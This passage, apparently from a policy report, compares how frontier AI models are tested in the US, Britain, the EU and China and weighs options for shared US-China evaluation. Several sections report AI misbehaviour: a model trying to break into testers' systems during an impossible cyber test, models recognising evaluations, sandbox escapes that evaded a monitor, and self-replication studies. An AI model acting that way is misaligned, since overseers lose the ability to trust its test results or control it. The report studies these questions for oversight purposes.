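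Drezner and Vogel are most useful for explaining why a country adopts common rules at all, while Krasner, like Büthe and Mattli, is more useful for explaining whose version it adopts. All of them focus mainly on the rules. Coe and Vaynman's work on monitoring is a better guide to the three higher levels, where a government has to rely on what a rival has measured or decided.

### How far eight cases can settle it

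The table has eight rows, but nine conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 512 ways, so no statistical test could separate their effects. According to the OECD page on regulatory cooperation, data on costs and benefits are lacking, and earlier work cited there suggests that governments still have no framework for understanding which factors bring success.

The cases are also a biased sample. They are well documented partly because officials met, signed something or spent years on an assessment. Rivals that never began talking leave much less to study, though some of them may also have had a large market, a mature science and a shared danger. The conditions tend to occur together. Medicines have rich export markets, well-established tests and companies that pay for duplicate testing, so we cannot tell from their success which of these mattered most.

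Comparisons within one case are more useful than comparisons between cases, because fewer conditions change. The best example is from May 2025, when the United States changed its rules on who could own radio testing laboratories but kept the same tests and accreditation system. Distrust of the owner was enough to end data sharing, even though the technical conditions still supported it.

No comparison shows as clearly how such sharing begins, because China carried out its drug reforms, joined the ICH and issued its rules on foreign data within about three years.

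## How frontier AI models are tested in China, the United States and elsewhere

Britain founded the first government institute for testing frontier AI models in 2023, but no body has yet harmonised these tests as the ICH did drug trials. Each tester chooses its own tasks, tools and pass marks, so two competent teams can get quite different results from the same model. Governments also look for different dangers. American officials mostly check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, while the tests that Chinese law requires mainly cover what a chatbot says.

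### One evaluation, step by step

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their work, described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a fairly typical example of how an evaluation proceeds:

1. The testers choose a harm. Here it was hacking.
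2. They turn the harm into tasks. One of theirs, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.
3. They get access to the model. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 but not yet its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and its hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few of their usual tests.
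4. They give the model tools and decide how much effort to spend drawing out its abilities. Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each attempt at the network.
5. They score the attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model.
6. They compare the score with a threshold, a level at which somebody is supposed to act. The Kimi K3 assessment compares the model only with other models.
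7. They report the results. The two institutes published theirs a week after Moonshot released the model.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody first gave it a way in. They claimed no more because the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers put there deliberately.

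Testing whether a model has crossed a risk threshold is harder than testing a particular ability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, rates a model's biological capability as high if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testers won't ask novices to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and someone has to judge how good those substitutes are.

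### Why equal tests give unequal results

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries. In ten independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving the task at least once. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 20% and 89% for the same model. The 89% figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 20% figure matters more if the first failure would alert the defender.

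The 89% figure assumes that the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on every independent attempt. If it instead always solves one task in five and never solves the others, its score will still be 20% after ten attempts. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a report gives only the average.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. A score of 20% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 points (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50)), so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate between 0.3% and 45%. The two best models had completed the same network in six and seven of their ten attempts. The gap between one success and seven is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the gap between one and six falls just short. The average number of steps completed is more informative because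 it also counts partial progress.

Scores also depend on test settings. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It suspects differences in the instructions given to the model, the software that connects it to its tools, and the token budget. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower the models' scores, but left Kimi K3's in place. This difference probably had little effect, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

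A model can also cheat on a test. UK AISI describes a cyber test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but testers could mistake successful cheating for a genuine high score.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often detect from the text it is given that a situation is artificial, so it may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. A medicinal tablet behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, and Volkswagen's engines recognised emissions tests only because the company had programmed them to.

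Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three closed-source families tested, the newest model did best. However, transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them, so the choice of transcripts can change which model appears best.

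UK AISI's report of December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, covers whether models think about being tested unprompted, which is different from being able to recognise a test when asked. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, in 96% of runs in one test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

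The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, excluding refusals, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The testers had turned off its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

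Evaluators normally learn a good deal from a model's written reasoning, but models now need less of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the institute's report, concludes that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

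None of this proves that models behave better in tests than in use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead behave worse in a simulation if it believes the simulation has no consequences. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the institute, placed models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. When UK AISI later tested two newer Claude models, neither started any sabotage unprompted. The institute still could not rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised the test.

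Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity for evidence that awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct the result without knowing the direction of the effect.

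At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that evaluators now need access to a model's internal workings so they can look for unspoken awareness of being tested and try to suppress it. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its reasoning is sound. Outsiders can already examine the inside of a model whose developer publishes the weights, as many Chinese companies do. The leading American companies would have to give evaluators access to the inside of their models, which are their most valuable property.

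### Who tests in the United States

CAISI cannot require developers to submit models for testing. According to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second voluntary process. It calls for a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models" (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers may give the government access for up to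 30 days before release (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026)). Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but it also prevents other countries' laboratories from repeating the test.

The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

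CAISI has also become less open. The Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The centre nevertheless went on to assess GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, and published the Kimi K3 results in July. Both models are Chinese, so the order, if the reports are right, may have applied mainly to American ones. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had been asking its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026).

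### Britain, the European Union and the international network

UK AISI is part of a government department and has studied more than 30 frontier systems, but it too depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had done so (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The institute tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release.

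During a cyber test at UK AISI that summer, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which nobody had asked them to do. Drug trials rarely put people outside the trial at risk. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluation work at the end of September.

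The European Union relies more on law. Under its AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Under the code, developers should generally use outside evaluators as well as run their own tests.

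The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as it is now called, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan but not China. Its joint exercises test evaluation methods more than the models themselves. In one exercise, members ran safety tests on two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Both the models' safeguards and the automated graders, which members checked against human reviewers, worked better in some languages than in others. A lower score in Farsi might therefore reflect a less safe model, a poor translation or a grading error.

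### China's tests and frameworks

CnAISDA, which China presented to foreign governments in Paris in February 2025, includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has no regulatory powers. Companies and CnAISDA's member institutions do most of the testing, including testing under the rules of China's internet regulator.

Those rules are the strictest of any described here, though they are mostly about content. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator. A national standard lists 31 risks, in groups that include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws samples from its banks:

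- Of at least 1,000 answers, 90% or more must be acceptable.
- Of at least 300 questions that the service should refuse, it must refuse 95% or more.
- Of at least 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The third rule stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a 90% score is under two points, so the test is statistically far more precise than most tests of dangerous abilities. But a model could pass it easily and still be very good at hacking.

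Two other Chinese documents address those dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, covers the misuse of knowledge about weapons and the loss of human control. Its second version, issued in September 2025, grades risk by where and how widely people use a system and how capable it is. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risk. Under this framework, developers should add protections when a model crosses a yellow line and suspend development or deployment when it crosses a red one.

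The Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed an international set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024, under which developers define what level of risk is intolerable and say how they will stay below it. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that included testing their models by simulating attacks. These commitments did not oblige them to publish the results.

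| Framework | Main risks | Threshold | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Each developer defines its own tiers | Voluntary route to meeting legal duties |
| US executive order | Cyberattacks | Classified | Voluntary |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Misuse, including cyber, biological and chemical; loss of control; accidents; harm to society | Yellow and red lines | Voluntary |
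| TC260 framework | Flaws in the technology, misuse, wider effects on society | Graded levels of risk | Guidance |
| Chinese content standard | 31 risks, mostly about content | 90%, 95% and 5% | Regulators apply it to public services |

The Shanghai framework and the EU code cover largely the same risks, including weapons, hacking, manipulation and models that escape control, but they agree much less on thresholds. Shanghai's red lines depend on who might misuse a model and where it is deployed, as well as on its abilities, so the same test score can cross one in some cases and not in others. Of the five frameworks, only the content standard has published pass marks that two laboratories could apply in the same way, but it is also the framework that Western governments would be least willing to adopt.

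### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in autumn 2025, compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less for the same results (Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025)). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report was "clear that American AI dominates", in a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, objected that CAISI had found no back door or spyware and was presenting ordinary weaknesses as a foreign threat. The measurements could still be accurate, but a Chinese official would have an easy excuse to ignore them.

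CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro more carefully. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, ran the model itself on cloud-based chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then put all the models on a single scale using a method from school examinations, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

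CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
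| PortBench (programming, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek V4 was level or ahead in mathematics and science but well behind on the two tests whose questions are not public. Keeping questions private is a good way to stop models from seeing the answers in training, but it also prevents DeepSeek from checking the result, and CAISI had yet to publish a full description of PortBench. UK AISI tested only hacking and found that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two friendly institutes' estimates are compatible only because they measured different things.

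Some American critics want more of these tests. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. He counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and wants the results to support restrictions on those models. He also writes that CAISI has found Chinese models becoming more aligned with the Communist Party with every release, in English as well as Chinese. This overstates the pattern, because CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

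### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have also tested American models, though the best-known results come from research institutions rather than the regulator. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its framework to Chinese and American models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry.

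In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models could replicate themselves, meaning that each could start a separate working copy of itself without human help. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team had given the models suitable tools, and the computer had little security.

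A few months later, UK AISI published its own test of self-replication, RepliBench, and concluded that current models did not yet pose a credible threat. RepliBench was much more demanding than the earlier test, requiring a model to obtain money and computing power, copy its weights out of a protected system and keep running without being shut down. With ten attempts at each task, the best model completed more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups, but it failed at some steps it would need in practice, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks.

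## Whether frontier AI evaluation meets the conditions

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss how to test frontier AI models before release, but most of the conditions for a shared evaluation are weaker than they were for medicines or mobile networks. Both governments fear some of the same harms, and anyone can check the models that Chinese companies publish. However, passing a test gives a developer little access to the other country's market, the measurements are unreliable, and some important tests are secret.

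### Harms that both sides fear

Officials in both China and the United States have named hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control as dangers of advanced AI. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

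Chernobyl is a hopeful precedent, because governments adopted two nuclear conventions within five months of the accident. Frontier AI differs in that a model that can break into computer networks is useful to any government with an intelligence service, while nuclear fallout was useful to none. One government may therefore welcome a high score on a hacking test that worries its rival.

Biological weapons and loss of control are closer to a reactor accident, because an engineered disease could kill people in both countries and neither government gains if a model escapes from the company that runs it. Hacking is more divisive, although *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see cybersecurity as a shared weakness on which the two countries could cooperate. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent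 said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thinks it is too early to treat AI as an arms-control problem. He told a Brookings Institution event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), that the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. This is a strong objection to a treaty limiting AI, but it has little force against shared tests, which could supply some of the missing data. Lewis considers standards and guidelines a more realistic subject for talks.

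### Market access and the cost of testing

Chinese drug companies follow ICH guidelines partly because they want to sell abroad. AI developers have less to gain from a common test. The leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and the United States limits which chips Chinese companies may buy. The Commerce Department tightened those limits three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

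Chinese models reach American users anyway, because a company that publishes its model's weights can reach users without anyone's permission. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, and they then used an open Chinese model instead.

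This shows that Americans want Chinese models, but it also weakens the incentive to meet a common standard. The FDA can reward a company for good evidence because it can otherwise keep the drug off the market, but the US government has no such control over a model that anyone can download.

Customers could provide some of the missing reward. Leasing companies want a European certificate before they buy the C919, and a bank might want a recognised test result before it adopts a model. Developers could also use such a result to win customers in other countries. Neither incentive is yet nearly as strong as access to the American drug market.

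Developers also save little by avoiding repeated tests. In the British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, each attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, ten attempts would cost at most $1,000. Designing the tasks costs far more, because experts have to build and try out each one, but testers are reluctant to share them.

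Delay could give developers a better reason to want joint testing. The American executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before release. If three governments each took 30 days, one after another, the release would slip by about three months, which is a long time in this industry.

### Domestic support and rival clubs

China's drug regulator used ICH membership to support reforms it already wanted. Chinese leaders at least say they want common rules for AI. In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Trump administration has resisted such rules. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, but that an idea that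 has become American policy stands in the way.

American reformers may have more success in the states. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that California could act first and build trust while Washington moved slowly, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. This would be a version of the California effect, and many leading developers are based in the state. But California cannot commit federal agencies to share tests with China.

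Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the ICH for China to join. The international network of AI testing institutes does not include China. In July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Drezner's theory predicts rival standards when great powers disagree, and the memberships of the two bodies already slightly resemble such a split.

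### Immature measurement and fast-changing models

The science of AI evaluation is much less mature than the science behind the ICH's early guidelines. Drug regulators could check proposed rules against data from old studies, but AI testers have no comparable record linking test scores to later harm and still disagree about how to run the tests.

These problems are a reason to delay a binding standard, since one written now might lock in a bad method, but they are also a reason to talk. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed technical exchanges on loss-of-control risks and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither country has solved these problems, so each has something to learn.

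Models also change faster than international bodies usually work. The ICH took 19 months to finalise its draft annex on clinical trials. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 showed. Even so, a test that separates good models from bad ones in January may be too easy by autumn.

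The difference in pace matters less if the standard leaves out the tasks. The ICH's 1998 guideline on foreign data has lasted because it explains how to judge whether results apply to another population and does not depend on any particular drug. An AI standard could specify how to record a model's tools, token budget and number of attempts, and testers could replace the tasks as models improve. But this would not help governments accept each other's final decisions, because an approval covers one version of a model, and the developer may have replaced that version before a second government decides whether to accept the approval.

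### Secrets and the ability to check

ICH methods are public, but publishing a test for dangerous AI abilities can be dangerous. Questions about growing a pathogen show a reader which steps experts consider difficult, and a hacking task may contain a software flaw that nobody has fixed. The results are sensitive too, because they reveal which attacks a country's models can carry out. Chinese laboratories will not have access to the American cyber benchmark even if relations improve, because it is classified.

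Much of the work around the tasks is safer to share. Testers could compare how they calculate margins of error, check automated graders or build sandboxes, the enclosed environments in which they run models. Sheehan gave the example of how to build sandboxes that would really constrain the models. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities are more sensitive, because a developer could use some of them to make its product stronger.

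Governments may also want the talks partly for intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument might win over sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections.

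Test results are easiest to check for models with published weights. Two laboratories can each calculate a digital fingerprint from their copy of the weights and compare the two. If the fingerprints match, the laboratories almost certainly have the same model and can repeat each other's tests, so a government that invented a result would run a high risk of exposure. A similar match was harder to establish for Huawei's equipment, where British engineers tried for years and mostly failed.

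Outsiders who test a closed model depend on its developer, who can change the model or withdraw access. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested closed American models but could not examine their internal workings. The leading American models are closed and many of the best Chinese ones are open, so the United States can check China's claims far more easily than China can check American ones. China might ask for something in return, or its companies might stop publishing model weights.

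Open weights still leave opportunities to cheat. Anyone can retrain a published model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, so a test of the original does not cover altered copies. Neither government can test a model that the other country's developers have not released, and a government with something to hide would keep its most dangerous model unreleased.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

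| Date | Meeting or statement | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint statement |
| May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | Agreement to hold new talks on AI safety |
| 20 September 2026 | Trade talks in New York | United States proposes alerts about AI incidents |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
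| 10 November 2026 | Bessent's remarks in New York | He expects the two sides to exchange testing practices |
| 19 November 2026 | Leaders meet in Shenzhen | Agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions |

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The governments held no second round under President Biden, though that November he and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

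When the talks resumed under Trump, the US took an openly competitive position. In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to start from American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world". The ICH's founders also wrote most of their rules before China joined, but they could offer China access to their markets in return.

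The two governments use different names for the dialogue they set up in September. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and says both leaders agreed to the term. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Testers would need to agree on which systems they meant, though the difference in names may be only a matter of taste. The ICH maintains a dictionary of side effects because it considers shared terms important.

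Trump wanted no new rules from the talks. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI. His position would still allow governments to compare test methods, since each could use what it learned under its own laws, but it leaves little room for an international body with power over American developers.

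Bessent went furthest on testing on 10 November, when he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not mention testing.

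It is unclear whether any technical exchange has taken place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions AI risks but no work on testing, and Bessent afterwards emphasised the agreement on military decisions. On 24 November, Caixin reported that the next round of the dialogue was still due that month. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Experts without authority

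One argument for expecting little from the talks is that neither country has a body with both the expertise to test AI models and the authority to require tests. CAISI and CnAISDA have the expertise but cannot compel developers. China's internet regulator can require tests, but these mostly cover what chatbots say.

Economic officials have led the talks so far. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, led the September talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as part of the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round. In October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend.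 Its spokeswoman referred him to the responsible Chinese authorities without naming them, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

By contrast, the FDA and China's drug regulator employ scientists who can debate a toxicity study, and the agencies can then put the resulting guideline into effect. Placing AI under the trade talks also ties it to disputes over tariffs and chip controls, whereas technical work has lasted longest when governments kept it apart from such disputes.

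The argument is a little too simple, however. The National Security Agency, which helps to lead work on the American cyber benchmark, has both expertise and authority, but an intelligence agency has more reason than most to keep its methods from China. Senior officials are also useful at the start. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that Chinese experts need a "green light from the top" before they can engage. The ICH solved a similar problem by letting experts, including those from industry, write the text while regulators kept the final vote. The AI dialogue could similarly give CAISI and CnAISDA a written mandate and a deadline for reporting back.

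### Exchanging methods

Exchanging test methods would require the least trust, because neither side would have to accept the other's results. American and Chinese testers would explain to each other how they set up a sandbox, limit a model's tools or look for signs that it recognises a test.

The closest precedent is the work on 5G standards with Huawei. Participants had a practical reason to agree, because phones built to different specifications would not connect. Two AI laboratories can use incompatible tests indefinitely and their systems will still work, so an exchange on AI testing would depend more on political goodwill.

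It might also need legal protection, because the US exceptions to export controls cover only standards work. The Chinese developer Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, and American companies would probably want written assurance before their staff discussed unpublished methods with Zhipu's.

### Testing the same open model

Laboratories in both countries could run the same tests on the same open-weight models, perhaps one Chinese and one American. They would keep their results private until both had finished, then publish them together. This would let them share data without trusting each other, because either side could repeat the other's work.

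Suppose each laboratory makes 50 independent attempts with a model that succeeds 20% of the time. If their methods are identical, their scores could still differ by as much as 16 points by chance (1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 50)). Each laboratory would need about 490 attempts to reduce this margin to 5 points. If each attempt used 100 million tokens, this would cost each laboratory about $49,000 at the invented price above, which two governments could easily afford. A gap of more than 5 points would then be evidence of a real difference in method.

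The proposal resembles the work on the first AP1000 and EPR reactors, when foreign regulators and China's NNSA observed the same equipment and drew their own conclusions. The comparison fails because an AI model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The two laboratories might therefore agree on a score that misrepresents how the model behaves in ordinary use. They would also learn nothing directly about the closed American models.

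### Common reporting formats

A common format would make results easier to compare even if each country kept its own tests. It could require testers to state the exact model version, the number of attempts, the tools and token budget, and whether safeguards were on. The ICH did much the same with its common layout for drug applications. But drug companies use that layout because they need approval, while American AI developers have no general duty to submit test results to their government.

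In a related proposal, 玉渊谭天 lists questions that the two governments could settle, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

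Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including incidents that are already public. That seems sensible, because officials could learn to use the channel before they had to decide what to disclose in a crisis.

The precedent for notifying other countries when a model escapes its developer's control is the convention on notification of nuclear accidents. Other countries can detect fallout, as Sweden did after Chernobyl, but an escaped model may leave no trace abroad, or a trace that looks like ordinary hacking. It would therefore be easier for a government to stay silent about an escaped model than about a nuclear accident.

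### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country's regulation met agreed standards. Participating governments would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them.

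The proposal draws on ICAO, which audits how well governments oversee aviation. The United States already bars a country's airlines from adding US flights if the FAA finds that the country does not oversee them to ICAO standards. The proposal would therefore supply the market reward that AI testing lacks. An assessor could also examine a regulator without seeing the secrets of every model.

The comparison with aviation is weak. ICAO had agreed minimum standards before it began to audit countries, and AI has no such standards. A country can turn away an airliner more easily than it can identify every product designed with the help of an uncertified model. Trade sanctions against China or the United States would be very expensive for the countries imposing them. An assessor would have little to examine in the United States, where testing before release is voluntary and the president rejects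 global rules. Reviews without penalties, like those the IAEA carried out in China, would be easier to start, but they still require a country to have a regulator to review.

### Benchmarking among democracies

Democratic governments could instead agree on tests among themselves and leave China out for now. Their testing institutes already work together, allies can share more sensitive tasks with each other, and these governments do not need China's permission to test its open models.

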